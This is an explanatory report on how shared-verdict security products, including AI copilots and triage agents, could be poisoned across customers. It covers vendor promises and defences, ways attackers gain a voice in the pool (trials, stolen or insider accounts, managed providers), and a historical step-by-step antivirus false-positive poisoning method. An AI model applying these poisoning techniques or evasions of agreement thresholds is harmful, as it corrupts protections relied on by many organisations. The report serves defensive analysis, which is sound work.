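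Users can mark an answer as right, inappropriate or in need of improvement. These ratings go directly to Microsoft, by a different path from the captured data, and Microsoft credits them with enabling "rapid fixes and model adjustments". An adjustment could mean retraining a model, rewriting its instructions or repairing a faulty connection to another product. According to the older privacy page, an administrator must open a support ticket to stop the collection of ratings, so a customer that has switched off both data-sharing options is probably still sending them. Microsoft does not explain how much one tenant's ratings count.

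The switches may also miss the verdicts that matter most, which are analysts' grades on incidents. The switches cover data from Security Copilot, but analysts record those grades in Microsoft Defender, the wider security product. Freitas and Gharib trained Guided Response on those grades. According to Microsoft's older privacy page, the company's other security products may share data as their own documentation describes. A customer could therefore switch off everything in the Copilot menu and still contribute grades to a model that other tenants use.

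The older page gives two limits for how long Microsoft keeps shared data after a customer opts out, 30 days in one passage and 180 in another. Both limits apply to the stored data, not to any model Microsoft has already trained on it.

### Whether the triage agent's lessons stay with the customer

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent appears to keep the lessons it stores from analysts' explanations within one tenant. Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents* describes a menu that lets analysts send feedback either to the agent, where it goes into memory, or to Microsoft's development team. Microsoft's *Manage Security Copilot agents* specifies that feedback sent to Microsoft does not enter the agent's memory.

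Microsoft's guide to the triage agent doesn't explicitly say that lessons stay inside the tenant, but the design suggests they do. The customer's administrators can see every lesson and who wrote it, and removing the agent also removes its feedback. Neither feature would make much sense if lessons were pooled across customers. Microsoft is more explicit about Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. Its *Guarding AI memory* (2026) says that Copilot's memories are under tenant isolation and that each update creates a log entry, which a SOC can monitor for suspicious changes.

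The triage agent has several checks on what enters its memory. An analyst needs at least the same permissions as the agent to teach it and can give feedback only once per alert. Before saving the feedback, the analyst sees how the agent has interpreted their explanation. The software also checks that the feedback is relevant to the email and doesn't contradict earlier feedback. Microsoft seems to have added the preview and the conflict warning after the first public version, because an earlier document on its agents lists both as missing.

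The conflict check can protect a false lesson if an attacker teaches it first. Suppose an attacker breaks into an analyst's account at A and teaches the agent that invoices from a certain domain are always legitimate. When an honest analyst later tries to teach it the opposite, the software reports a conflict with the stored lesson. The analyst can reword the correction, but only a user with the Security Administrator role can reject the original, so the false lesson stays in force until one does. The warning does at least alert the analyst to the false lesson, which a system that silently kept both versions would not do.

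### Promises about secrecy and promises about influence

Most of the public promises about pooled data concern confidentiality, which means keeping information from people who shouldn't see it. Data leakage is a failure of confidentiality, but cross-customer contamination is a failure of integrity, which means keeping information correct and free from tampering.

Microsoft's promises for Security Copilot are typical. Microsoft states in its data-handling FAQ that it keeps each customer's data "logically isolated" from other customers', meaning that software separates the data even if it sits on the same machines. Microsoft also encrypts the data and restricts its own engineers' access to it. It promises not to sell any data that customers choose to share or pass it to third parties. Microsoft could keep all these promises even if one customer's ratings changed the answers that another receives.

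The certificates that Microsoft lists have a similar emphasis. One is SOC 2, an American standard under which independent auditors examine a service provider's controls. Microsoft cites it for security, availability and confidentiality. For Security Copilot, the FAQ does not mention processing integrity, an optional SOC 2 category that covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. An audit in that category would not necessarily test for poisoning.

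SentinelOne states that customer data "is never used to train models", and the same page credits a worldwide community of analysts with refining Community Verdict. Both claims could be true if SentinelOne doesn't count an analyst's verdict as customer data, or if the software looks up and tallies other customers' verdicts without training anything on them. In either case, one customer's verdict could still affect another's results, so the promise about training doesn't rule out cross-customer influence.

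Ironscales lets customers collaborate anonymously, which stops one customer from learning that another was attacked. But anonymity also stops a customer from judging whether another's verdicts are reliable. Only the vendor can do that, and customers have to trust that it does.

Opting out usually works in one direction only. If B switches off sharing in Security Copilot, it withholds its own data but still uses whatever shared model Microsoft provides. KnowBe4 instead lets customers control what they receive. They have to enable the Global Blocklist to get its entries, and *PhishER Plus Features* describes a private list as an alternative. However, KnowBe4 compiles the global list from all its customers' blocklists, so a customer that declines to receive entries may still contribute them. For a company worried about contamination, controlling what it receives is more useful than controlling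 what it shares.

### The defences that vendors describe

The strongest defence described for any of the pooled products is Bassill's for EmilyAI, and it appears under the heading of privacy. EmilyAI can pass a pattern found at one customer to a "fleet" model that helps protect the rest. Under the conditions Bassill sets out, the customer must have consented, the software must remove identifying details, a minimum number of tenants must have seen the pattern, and a waiting period must pass. The minimum varies with the type of evidence, and customers cannot negotiate it below a set floor.

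Bassill says the minimum and the waiting period are meant to stop anyone from tracing a pattern to its source. The minimum also limits poisoning, because a single hostile tenant cannot promote a false pattern alone. How much it helps depends on how many tenants it requires, which Bassill doesn't disclose, and on whether one attacker can control several of them. He acknowledges the drawback that B gets no warning from A's experience until enough other customers have had the same one.

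EmilyAI keeps a tamper-evident log of which tenant each pattern came from, when the software promoted it and under which rules. Bassill designed the log so that a regulator could check how the firm had used a customer's data. It could also help with recovery, because it would let the firm find everything that a poisoner had contributed. This is Bassill's account of his own product. He also claims that, among the products he evaluated, competitors based on language models mostly fail to address sharing between tenants.

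Intezer, which sells an automated SOC service, addresses bad verdicts directly, but within a single customer's environment. Its Org Brain learns from a customer's closed cases and updates its memory after every investigation. In MSSP Alert's *Intezer’s Org Brain brings continuous learning to the SOC*, chief executive Itai Tevet warns that "bad data compounds fast" in a system that learns continuously. A separate model reviews what the investigating agent got right or wrong. The software also compares each new conclusion with its existing memory and flags contradictions or weak evidence. Tevet says this keeps one bad verdict from automatically becoming a permanent lesson.

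This should work better against an occasional mistake than against a deliberate campaign, because a system that checks for consistency might treat twenty consistent false verdicts as good evidence. Tevet also says that a human override "always wins", which helps when the software is wrong but would also let an attacker with override access replace correct verdicts. Fewer than 2% of alerts on Intezer's platform need human review, and the company hopes to get close to 1%, which would give honest analysts fewer chances to notice a false lesson. Intezer has not yet published accuracy figures for Org Brain.

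Elastic's SOC guards its AI agents against outsiders but accepts whatever its own analysts decide. One agent reads past cases for patterns and has no tools, so malicious text hidden in a case cannot make it run searches or take other actions. Elastic also gave analysts a button that closes a case and records that the AI was correct. The closed case can then join the history that the agents consult for the next 30 days. If a hurried analyst clicks the button on a wrong verdict, the agents can later read their own mistake as a human judgement.

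Microsoft tests Security Copilot against attempts to make the model ignore its safety rules and attempts to plant instructions in the text it reads. The evaluations it lists do not include false ratings from a customer. CrowdStrike recognises poisoning as a general problem, and its *Five Questions Security Teams Need to Ask to Use Generative AI Responsibly* advises buyers to ask how a product protects against it.

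A vendor that doesn't disclose a defence may still have one. Vendors have a good reason to keep thresholds and weights secret, as Microsoft does for TITAN, because an attacker who knows that five tenants must agree will set up five accounts. But a vendor can outline a scheme without revealing its settings. CrowdSec, which pools reports of hostile internet addresses, and Cloudmark, which pools reports of spam, have both done this for their reputation weighting.

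Buyers can ask for that outline. Bassill suggests three questions for vendors: which of the customer's data trains the model and how often, how the vendor anonymises it, and what record of consent it keeps. All three concern data that leaves the customer. A buyer worried about contamination would also need to ask how many independent customers must agree before a shared verdict changes what the product does, and whether the vendor could remove one customer's influence after discovering that that customer's verdicts were false.

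## How an attacker could gain a voice in the pool

An attacker who wants to mislead a pooled system needs verdicts that the vendor will count. These verdicts can come from the attacker's own account, a stolen account, a bribed employee or an honest analyst whom the attacker has fooled. These methods differ in price, the number of tenants they give the attacker, how much the vendor is likely to trust those tenants, and the risk of discovery.

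### Spammers' attempts to retrain Gmail

Spammers tried to poison Gmail's spam filter through its feedback button years before security copilots existed. Users can report that a message in the spam folder is not spam, and the filter learns from these reports. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate to skew the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Other attackers used feedback to get legitimate content penalised. Bursztein reproduces a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor.

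These attempts show that criminals understood the method and thought it worth the effort. Bursztein gives no figures for the effect on the filter, so it is unclear whether the method worked. Anyone can open a Gmail account for free, and Bursztein describes very active black markets in online accounts. A business security product usually costs money and has far fewer customers, so each voice is harder to get but may count for more.

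More recent reports, from 2025 and 2026, describe several ways criminals get access to security products. Where these reports give a motive, it is usually to test malware, avoid detection or switch off protection. None describes a customer poisoning a security copilot for other customers. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the reports are about stolen access, not false verdicts, and often only the vendor could see that one tenant's verdicts had changed another's results.

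The table compares the ways in. Its last two columns are judgements, not measurements.

| Way in | Cost to the attacker | Voices gained | Credibility | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trial | Little or nothing | One per trial | Low, with no past record | High if the vendor recognises the attacker's equipment |
| Bought subscription | A licence and a convincing false company | One per company | Low at first, then rising | Moderate, mostly at the time of sale |
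| Customer's analyst account | From $10 for an untested password | One | As good as the customer's own record | Moderate, because the real analysts are still at work |
| Insider at a customer | Offers of more than $20,000 | One | As good as the customer's own record | Low |
| Insider at the vendor | $25,000 in one reported deal | Potentially every tenant | Very high | Depends on whether colleagues review the work |
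| Managed provider | One stolen credential or deceived administrator | Dozens or hundreds | High, as each tenant has its own history | Rises with the number of tenants used |
| No account | The cost of sending the attack | One for each customer whose analyst it fools | High, as the verdicts are sincere | Low until somebody looks again |

### Opening an account

The cheapest way for an attacker to join the pool is through a free trial. In September 2025 the security company Huntress described an attacker who, while researching a rival product, clicked on a Huntress advertisement and started a trial. Huntress's analysts removed the software from the attacker's computer 84 minutes after the attacker installed it. They knew the machine's name from earlier incidents, and they found malware on it and signs that the attacker was trying to break into victims' accounts.

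A careful attacker would leave fewer clues but could grade only the alerts in their own tenant, and a new account with one quiet computer has hardly any. The attacker could stage suspicious activity to produce more alerts, but that would also give the vendor more to examine.

It is unclear how much a trial customer's verdicts count. Huntress requires no credit card on its trial form and asks users to accept its terms of service, but the form itself does not explain how the company treats feedback from trials. Any vendor could leave trial tenants out of its training data, and has good reason to, but a buyer would have to ask to be sure.

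An attacker looks more credible as a paying customer. SentinelOne's *Top Tier Target*, an account of attacks on the company, describes a ransomware group called Nitrogen that impersonates real businesses, using lookalike web domains and email addresses, to buy genuine licences for security products. It favours small resellers that make few checks. Some vendors review requests for trial licences by hand, but *EvilEDR* (Alachkar, Gaastra and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sophisticated attacker can pass this review by posing as a legitimate organisation.

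Such licences let a group test its malware and look for ways around the product, and could also let it grade alerts. Each extra voice needs another convincing company with its own licence and alerts, so outvoting thousands of tenants this way would be expensive. Satisfying a rule that five tenants must agree would cost much less.

### Taking over a customer's account

An attacker who steals an analyst's account also gains the customer's reputation. Criminals often get passwords from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from infected computers. Cyble (2025), a company that monitors criminal markets, found that thousands of logins connected with security vendors had leaked in the first three weeks of January 2025, some on sale for as little as $10. The logins involved at least 14 vendors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cybersecurity Vendors' Credentials Found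 on Dark Web* (2025), and most appeared to belong to customers. Cyble did not test whether the logins worked. A second login check, such as a code from a phone, should make many of them useless.

Criminals can also buy access to security consoles, the control panels customers use to manage the product. SentinelOne describes a busy trade in such access. An intruder already in a company's network may find console credentials there. ThreatRoundup's *Stealer Log, No MFA, Domain Admin* (2026) summarises the security company CyberProof's investigation of an intruder who started with one stolen password, then read access tokens for security tools, along with more passwords, in shared folders. Nobody noticed until the intruder scanned a decoy server.

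An attacker can break into many unrelated companies, but most of the effort is wasted. In June 2026, one automated password-guessing campaign made 81 million login attempts on Microsoft 365 and got into 78 accounts at 64 organisations in two weeks, according to Huntress (2026). Few employees have permission to grade security alerts, so 78 accounts might include one or two belonging to analysts, or none.

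The real analysts may notice a case that they don't remember closing, though in a busy SOC nobody may look at it again.

### Insiders at the customer or the vendor

An attacker could bribe an analyst at a customer instead of stealing the analyst's password. SentinelOne reports that criminal groups have offered employees more than $20,000 for help getting into the companies they work for. A bribed analyst has the same single voice in the pool as a thief with that analyst's password, but is harder to spot because the logins come from the usual person at the usual computer.

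An insider at the vendor could do far more damage. Where the vendor's analysts label the training data, as at CrowdStrike, a dishonest analyst could put false expert verdicts into a model that every customer uses. In November 2025, CrowdStrike confirmed that it had dismissed an employee for sharing pictures of his screen with outsiders (Paganini, 2025, *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers*). The hackers told reporters that they had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access to the company's network, according to Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42 (2025). CrowdStrike said that its systems were never compromised, and the reported leak consisted of pictures, not altered verdicts.

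An attacker could also get a job on a team that labels alerts. SentinelOne has linked about 360 fake identities and more than 1,000 job applications it received to North Korean IT workers, some of whom applied to its threat intelligence team. An impostor who labels alerts would be well placed to mislabel them on purpose, although a colleague's routine review might expose repeated errors.

### Managed providers

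A managed service provider runs technology for other companies, often dozens or hundreds of them. If its staff also grade security alerts for those clients, an attacker who compromised one account at the provider could submit verdicts for many tenants, each with its own contract and history.

Criminals already target managed service providers. Alspach (2026), in *Major Ransomware Groups Among Biggest Attackers Of MSP Customers*, quotes a CrowdStrike manager who had heard of the group behind the Akira ransomware carrying out more than ten attacks involving these providers in a year. In a campaign that Sophos tracked in January 2025, an administrator at one provider received a phishing email disguised as a login alert from ScreenConnect, a tool for controlling computers remotely.

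In October 2026, attackers used a single credential to break into many organisations' Microsoft 365 tenants. The credential belonged to a backup service from ConnectWise, which sells software to managed service providers. The service needs broad access to each client's Microsoft 365 data, and the credential worked at every organisation that had granted this access. Huntress confirmed break-ins at at least 162 tenants (Zorz, 2026, *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access*). The attackers' sign-ins took less than two and a half hours, with a few seconds between one customer and the next. ConnectWise suspended the service and two connected ones. It told Jones (2026) that it had no evidence of damage to the backup data (*ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users*).

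The reported access was to customers' Microsoft 365 data, and neither account mentions false verdicts, so this was not a case of poisoning. But if the credential had also let its holder grade alerts, a rule that five tenants must agree would not have stopped someone with access to 162. Counting all of a provider's clients as one voice would not have stopped them either, because the victims were clients of many different providers. To catch the attack, the vendor would have had to notice that all the verdicts came from one application.

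A sweep of that size attracts attention. The sign-ins came from a hosting company's address instead of the Microsoft cloud addresses that the backup service normally used. An intruder who used only ten of the tenants, spread over a month, would have been less conspicuous.

### Deceiving an honest analyst

An attacker may not need an account. In the campaign that Sophos tracked, the phishing site showed its fake login page only to people who arrived through the link in the email. Anyone who went to the site directly, as a researcher might, landed on the genuine service's website. An analyst who checks a suspicious address this way sees nothing wrong and may mark the email as harmless. Sophos notes that the feature is common in phishing kits of this type.

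Each customer whose analyst falls for the trick gives the attacker a voice. Feedback from these customers is especially persuasive because they are real customers with good records and no connection to one another. Requiring several customers to agree is little help if the same trick fools all of them. But the attacker can't choose who falls for it, and one analyst who looks more carefully can give the vendor evidence that the others were wrong.

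An attacker can exploit even correct verdicts. In an early experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a learning spam filter called SpamBayes useless by manipulating only 1% of the messages it trained on. Anyone who can send email can supply messages to such a filter. If phishing emails contain many phrases from ordinary invoices, and analysts correctly mark them as phishing, the filter may start to block ordinary invoices. Attackers have similarly sent doctored files to the exchanges where antivirus companies share samples.

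### Why one established customer can outweigh many new ones

The best evidence on how influence is distributed in such a pool is almost two decades old. PhishTank is a public website where anyone can report a suspected phishing page and registered users vote on whether the report is correct. Confirmed reports go to anti-phishing tools. Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, examined about 200,000 reports from February to September 2007.

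Twenty-five moderators cast 74% of the 881,511 votes. The busiest voters each cast more than 100,000 votes, while participants who were not moderators averaged about 60. An attacker who took over one of the busiest accounts would therefore have had as many votes as about 1,600 ordinary participants.

Experienced contributors were also more accurate. Voters rejected 44% of reports from people who submitted only one, but just 1.2% of those from the most active submitters. The gap was smaller for votes. PhishTank did not publish how each person voted, so Moore and Clayton instead measured the share of people's votes that were on disputed reports. It was 14% for people with fewer than 100 votes and 3.7% for the most active voters. This is a good reason to give experienced contributors more weight, and PhishTank's developers said they already weighted votes by past accuracy. But anyone who steals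 an accurate contributor's account also gets its extra weight.

New accounts can earn a good record too. This was easy on PhishTank, where 97% of reports were genuine, so a person who voted "phishing" every time would almost always be right. Security alerts are less predictable, since no single grade accounted for even half of the incidents in Microsoft's data. A patient attacker could still look reliable by agreeing with whatever the product suggests, but would have to pay for a subscription in the meantime. An attacker who compromises a customer that has been accurate for years has that customer's record from the first day.

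False verdicts are also harder to spot when they come from an established customer. Suppose a company has graded 5,000 alerts and got 95% of them right. If an intruder adds 50 false verdicts, the company's accuracy falls only to about 94%, which could easily pass for normal variation. A new customer whose only 50 verdicts are false has an accuracy of zero. Vendors may also hesitate to exclude a productive contributor over some mistakes. PhishTank's most active submitter also had the most rejected reports, 578, so a fixed limit on errors would have excluded that submitter.

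Shared errors may reveal a group of new accounts, but honest people also make the same errors. Moore and Clayton identified 161 users who voted mostly on disputed reports, and found that they voted on the same reports nearly 90 times as often as chance would predict. That figure exaggerates the effect, because only about 3% of reports were disputed, so these users' votes were bound to overlap. A rough correction puts the overlap at two to ten times chance. Moore and Clayton thought shared mistakes were a more likely explanation than fraud. They also found 42 decisions that PhishTank later reversed, 12 of which had been unanimous. Voters once judged eBay's main website to be phishing.

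Requiring more people to agree delays confirmation. A company that relied on its own staff confirmed ordinary phishing sites an average of 16 hours before PhishTank did. Phishing campaigns are so short that such a delay would remove most of the benefit of pooling.

Whether an old account is more dangerous than many new ones depends on what the vendor counts. Adding up graded alerts, or weighting them by past accuracy, favours the old account, while counting organisations favours the new ones. TITAN can count both ways.

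Chia and Knapskog (2012), in *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security*, found that participation was uneven in Web of Trust, a service in which users rate websites, as it was in PhishTank. It was also uneven, but less so, among the customers who graded Microsoft's threat-hunting agent. Moore and Clayton did not consider the corruption of a few heavy contributors a huge threat to PhishTank, because attackers were probably too disorganised to bribe its moderators. The recent offers of $20,000 and more to insiders make that assumption less safe for a security vendor today.

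## The antivirus precedent: copied verdicts and doctored files

Between about 2009 and 2013, somebody repeatedly tricked antivirus companies into treating harmless programs as malware. The companies shared suspicious files and their verdicts on them, and many acted on a rival's verdict without checking it. Nobody has publicly identified the culprits. The episode is the best-documented poisoning of pooled verdicts in security products, though the pooling was between vendors rather than customers.

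### How antivirus companies came to share verdicts

VirusTotal, a website that opened in 2004 and later became part of Google, was the main place where antivirus companies shared verdicts and malware samples. Anyone can upload a suspicious file there and see the verdicts of many antivirus engines, the programs that scan files for malware. According to VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016), antivirus companies received new malware samples in exchange for taking part. Companies also swapped samples directly and licensed one another's engines.

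They had good reason to cooperate. By 2010 an antivirus laboratory could receive tens of thousands of samples a day, according to *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a blog post by the vendor ESET. A rival's verdict could save time. *On the way to better testing*, published on Securelist the same year by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, gives the example of an analyst who knows where to start on a file because ten other companies identify it as a Trojan downloader, malware that fetches more malware.

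Product tests also rewarded companies for copying their rivals' verdicts, even wrong ones. Magazines commissioned cheap comparisons in which testers scanned hundreds of thousands of files. The testers could examine only some of these themselves, so they classified the rest by source and by how many engines flagged them. ESET mentions a test in which a file counted as malicious if at least four engines flagged it. An engine that correctly passed a harmless file would lose marks if enough rivals had wrongly flagged it.

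### How a doctored copy incriminates the original

Antivirus products of the time relied heavily on signatures, which are patterns of data that identify known malware. A poisoner could exploit them without submitting a verdict. Suppose the target is a printer installer:

1. The attacker copies the genuine installer and pastes in a fragment of data that company X's engine treats as a sign of malware. The fragment goes into a part of the file that holds icons or text, so the working code stays the same.
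2. The attacker uploads the doctored copy to VirusTotal, where X's engine flags it.
3. Company Y receives the file and sees X's verdict. Y's software trusts X, classifies the file as malware and automatically creates a signature for it.
4. If the software takes the signature from the pasted fragment, the genuine installer is safe. If it takes the signature from the working code, the signature also matches the genuine installer.
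5. Y sends the signature to its customers, and its product quarantines the genuine installer on their computers.

The trick works only if Y trusts X's verdict and Y's signature matches more than one exact file. A signature that matched only the doctored copy would do no harm, because no customer has that copy. But companies like broad signatures because they also catch slightly altered versions of real malware.

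### Open experiments with harmless files

Three organisations deliberately tested how readily engines would flag harmless files, and a fourth case happened by accident.

| Case | Harmless files | Who gave the first false verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German computer magazine, 2009 | 1 | Kaspersky Lab, at the magazine's request | More than 20 scanners after some months |
| Kaspersky Lab, 2010 | 20 | Kaspersky Lab, on 10 of the files | All 10 files, by up to 14 other companies, after ten days |
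| Dr.Web, 2012 or earlier | 2 | Other companies' engines | 7 products at first, half of the products a week later |
| Panda's test file, 2010 | 1 | Panda on purpose, then Kaspersky Lab by mistake | 22 more scanners in eight weeks |

In the first test, the magazine made a single harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab to flag it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Kaspersky Lab then repeated the test with 20 files of its own, deliberately giving ten of them false verdicts. Later accounts of this second test differ. Reuters mentions only the ten files with false verdicts, while Kaspersky Lab (2015) refers to all 20 uploads. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) attributes the ten files to the magazine.

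Fourteen companies was the maximum, not the typical result. ESET, whose own engine flagged none of the files, pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two, and that one had only called them "suspicious". Kaspersky Lab accepted that aggressive heuristics, rules that flag files with generally suspicious traits, probably caused some of the detections. Results for the ten files without a planted verdict could have shown how many, but the company's 2010 post doesn't give them. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (2015) quotes a 2012 forum post, supposedly by the company's co-founder Eugene Kaspersky, which says that nobody flagged those files. If this weak source is right, the planted verdicts explain nearly all of the detections.

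The error may also have spread beyond the ten files. ESET cited a journalist's report that at least two products later flagged another harmless program built with the same programming tool and settings. ESET wondered whether the planted verdicts had led the makers of those products to distrust anything the tool produced. A shared classifier could generalise from a customer's wrong labels in the same way.

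Boris Sharov, chief executive of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, told KrebsOnSecurity that Dr.Web had sent testing laboratories two slightly modified files and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files anyway, he said, and a week later half of all the products did. Sharov described this more than three years afterwards and did not name the products. Because Dr.Web had not planted a verdict, his account suggests that honest mistakes could spread much as planted ones did.

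The accident at Panda Security gave clearer evidence of copying. In March 2010 Panda published a harmless file that lets customers check their connection to its servers, which flag the file on purpose. On 20 March, Kaspersky Lab's engine wrongly identified it as Bredolab, a family of malware. Over the next eight weeks, 22 more scanners flagged the file, and 14 of them used the name Bredolab. Laboratories that made the same mistake independently would be unlikely to choose the same wrong name. Some of the scanners belonged to the same company, so not all 22 detections were separate decisions. Kaspersky Lab withdrew its signature soon after Panda wrote about the case.

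### Attacks on Microsoft and other companies

The experimenters used files that nobody needed. The attackers doctored copies of software that people had on their computers.

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus product wrongly flagged a Brother printer installer, an Epson service program and a small file utility. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. Dennis Batchelder, the company's director of antimalware research, later told Reuters that it took him about six hours to find the cause. The genuine printer software closely resembled a doctored copy that Microsoft had already classified as malicious.

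The poisoning began only a day before the false alarms. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes about 300 doctored copies of clean files that appeared between 6 March and 12 April. Somebody uploaded them to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address. Microsoft's software misclassified them as disguised malware and created a broad signature from the clean code. Many other companies passed the files on and added their own signatures. One of Microsoft's partners copied a signature and also produced a false positive.

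A second batch, from late April, contained about 2,000 files that were obviously junk. They were apparently meant to exploit a weakness in Microsoft's narrower signatures, which identified a file partly by a short checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents. Different files can have the same short checksum, so if a company flags a junk file, its product may also flag a popular program with the same checksum. Microsoft found a junk file that matched a clean program for playing old video games, but counted the incident as a near miss.

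Batchelder and Jia saw both batches as rehearsals, in which the attacker learned which verdicts each company trusted and how files moved between companies. The next step would be to aim a false positive at a chosen program. They searched three months of records for signs that this had already happened and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

Reuters reported that Microsoft eventually found thousands of good files that somebody had altered to look bad. According to the October 2013 presentation, however, only about 300 of the files began as good software, and the other 2,000 or so were junk.

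Two of the crafted files reached the August 2013 test collection of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. Vendors had passed the files to sample exchanges, and the laboratory ultimately trusted its sources. A company that correctly ignored the files could have lost marks for it.

Other companies reported similar trouble. AVG's former technology chief, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, told Reuters that bad samples arrived in waves, usually four times a year, for about four years until early 2013. Avast employees found many doctored network drivers, with duplicates for different language versions. These drivers let a computer use its network hardware, so a false positive on one could cut the computer off from the internet, although Reuters does not report that this happened.

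Kaspersky Lab says it was a victim too. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, wrote that in November 2012 the company's products wrongly flagged the games service Steam, the Mail.ru game centre and the Chinese chat program QQ. In the months before, the company had received several dozen doctored copies of these programs through VirusTotal and similar channels. The false positives started only when the developers released updates that closely resembled the doctored copies in the malware database. Microsoft's customers were affected within a day, but this case suggests that a poisoned entry can also have no effect for months, until a developer updates a legitimate program.

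The total damage is unclear. Security executives told Reuters that antivirus software flags clean files for many other reasons, and that companies often catch mistakes before they reach more than a few customers.

### The allegation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab of secretly sabotaging rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, for more than ten years, with a peak between 2009 and 2013. They said Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks himself, partly because he thought smaller rivals were copying his company's work. By their account, researchers would study a rival's engine for weeks or months, then doctor copies of common programs and upload them anonymously to VirusTotal. They said Microsoft was a target because many smaller companies followed its verdicts. The former employees declined to describe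 any specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer case.

Two weeks later Reuters reported on leaked emails, in a story The Moscow Times reprinted as *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*. In July 2009, Eugene Kaspersky apparently wrote that he increasingly wanted to "smack" AVG "with their falses". In emails from that October, he urged colleagues to consider "rubbing out" AVG and claimed that his company had used the same method against a competitor in China in 2002 and 2003.

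A former employee identified the Chinese competitor as Jiangmin. An anonymous expert who had worked with both companies said that Jiangmin copied Kaspersky Lab's detections, and that Kaspersky Lab therefore faked some of them to cause problems on Jiangmin's customers' computers. If true, Kaspersky Lab poisoned Jiangmin's detections with false verdicts alone, without having to trick another company's engine. Jiangmin's general manager declined to comment.

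Kaspersky Lab denied running a secret campaign to cause false positives and called such conduct unethical, dishonest and illegal. It acknowledged the 2010 experiment but said the files were harmless and useless, so flagging them could not disrupt anyone's computer. Kaspersky Lab (2015) responded to the second story by saying that the emails "may not be legitimate" and came from anonymous sources with a hidden agenda.

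Two competitors doubted the accusation. Sharov told KrebsOnSecurity that he was not sure Kaspersky Lab would have attacked other companies deliberately, and he questioned the timing of the story, which came as relations between the United States and Russia were worsening. Liam O'Murchu of Symantec said his company had investigated the attacks and had some suspects, but Kaspersky was not one of them. The Register's opinion piece *I've seen Kaspersky slap his staff with a walrus penis* (2015) quotes O'Murchu and argues that Kaspersky had little to gain and would have risked its place in the industry's exchanges.

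If genuine, the emails are evidence that Eugene Kaspersky wanted to harm AVG, which reported attacks in roughly the same years. They do not confirm that his company carried out those attacks, and no published evidence ties a particular doctored file to the company. Its claim to have been a victim is also hard to check, because it declined to give Reuters copies of the files it had received. The case against Kaspersky Lab is unproven, but the weakness was real, since Microsoft had documented it two years before the accusation.

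### How the companies repaired their systems

Antivirus companies had known about the problem since at least 2009. After quarreling publicly over the 2010 experiment, Kaspersky Lab and ESET published a joint statement on Securelist, *Cascading false positives*. They agreed on all the major points and noted that VirusTotal's makers had never endorsed using the service to decide whether a sample was malicious, but the attacks continued for another three years.

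In October 2013 leading companies met privately in Berlin, during the Virus Bulletin security conference, to compare what they knew, but they did not identify the culprit. According to Eugene Kaspersky, the possible culprits included another antivirus company and a powerful attacker learning how to avoid detection. Some participants told The Register that malware writers seemed the most likely suspects.

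Microsoft had already changed its system to look for doctored copies of clean files and give them only narrow signatures. Those signatures now required a match on a much longer checksum, which makes an accidental match with another program practically impossible. Microsoft also began monitoring incoming data for anomalies and changed its automatic rules to stop giving files "credit" for detections. It wanted companies that shared samples to state where each sample came from, which would make an anonymous upload less persuasive after several companies had passed it on.

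AVG said it stopped receiving bad samples after it installed special filters and improved its engine, though the attacker may have lost interest. By 2015, security executives told Reuters that false positives were much less of a problem, partly because companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without question.

VirusTotal added a collection of clean files, for which large software developers could supply details of their programs (VirusTotal, 2015). If an engine flagged one of these programs, VirusTotal would notify the engine's maker and leave the detection out of the count shown to users. It would also label the file as trusted when passing it to other companies, so they could ignore the mistaken verdict. With Microsoft's catalogue alone, companies corrected more than 6,000 false positives in the first week. That figure covers all false positives, not just those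 caused by poisoning. The collection was open only to very large developers, so small firms' programs did not get this protection.

Some companies apparently kept copying. In 2016 a Trend Micro executive claimed that some smaller firms used VirusTotal's data in place of their own signature files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses*. That May, VirusTotal began requiring any company that wanted to receive the verdicts to contribute its own engine, and new engines had to have a certificate or independent reviews. It also restated its rule that vendors should not copy one another's signatures without checking them independently.

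### Later attempts to poison training data

As antivirus companies moved towards machine learning, attackers could target the training data. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists a VirusTotal poisoning case from around 2020 in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks data so that attackers can demand payment. Somebody had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. They all had the same creation time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar.

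The uploader, whose identity and motive are unknown, had used a freely available tool to rewrite the code of one real ransomware file into many variants. Most of the variants would not run, but several vendors still classified them as the same ransomware. MITRE describes this as poisoning the data that machine-learning models use to recognise the ransomware family, but it gives no measurement of how any model's detections changed. The case is good evidence that vendors accepted bad samples, but not that customers were harmed.

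Another attack more closely resembled false customer feedback. *Protecting the Protector* (Parikh, Stewart and Treit, 2018) describes how someone sent Microsoft fake data that seemed to come from Windows 8 computers. The attacker wanted to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate, which identifies a software publisher. Malware signed with that certificate might then have looked trustworthy. Microsoft first noticed an unusual amount of traffic that its models could not classify.

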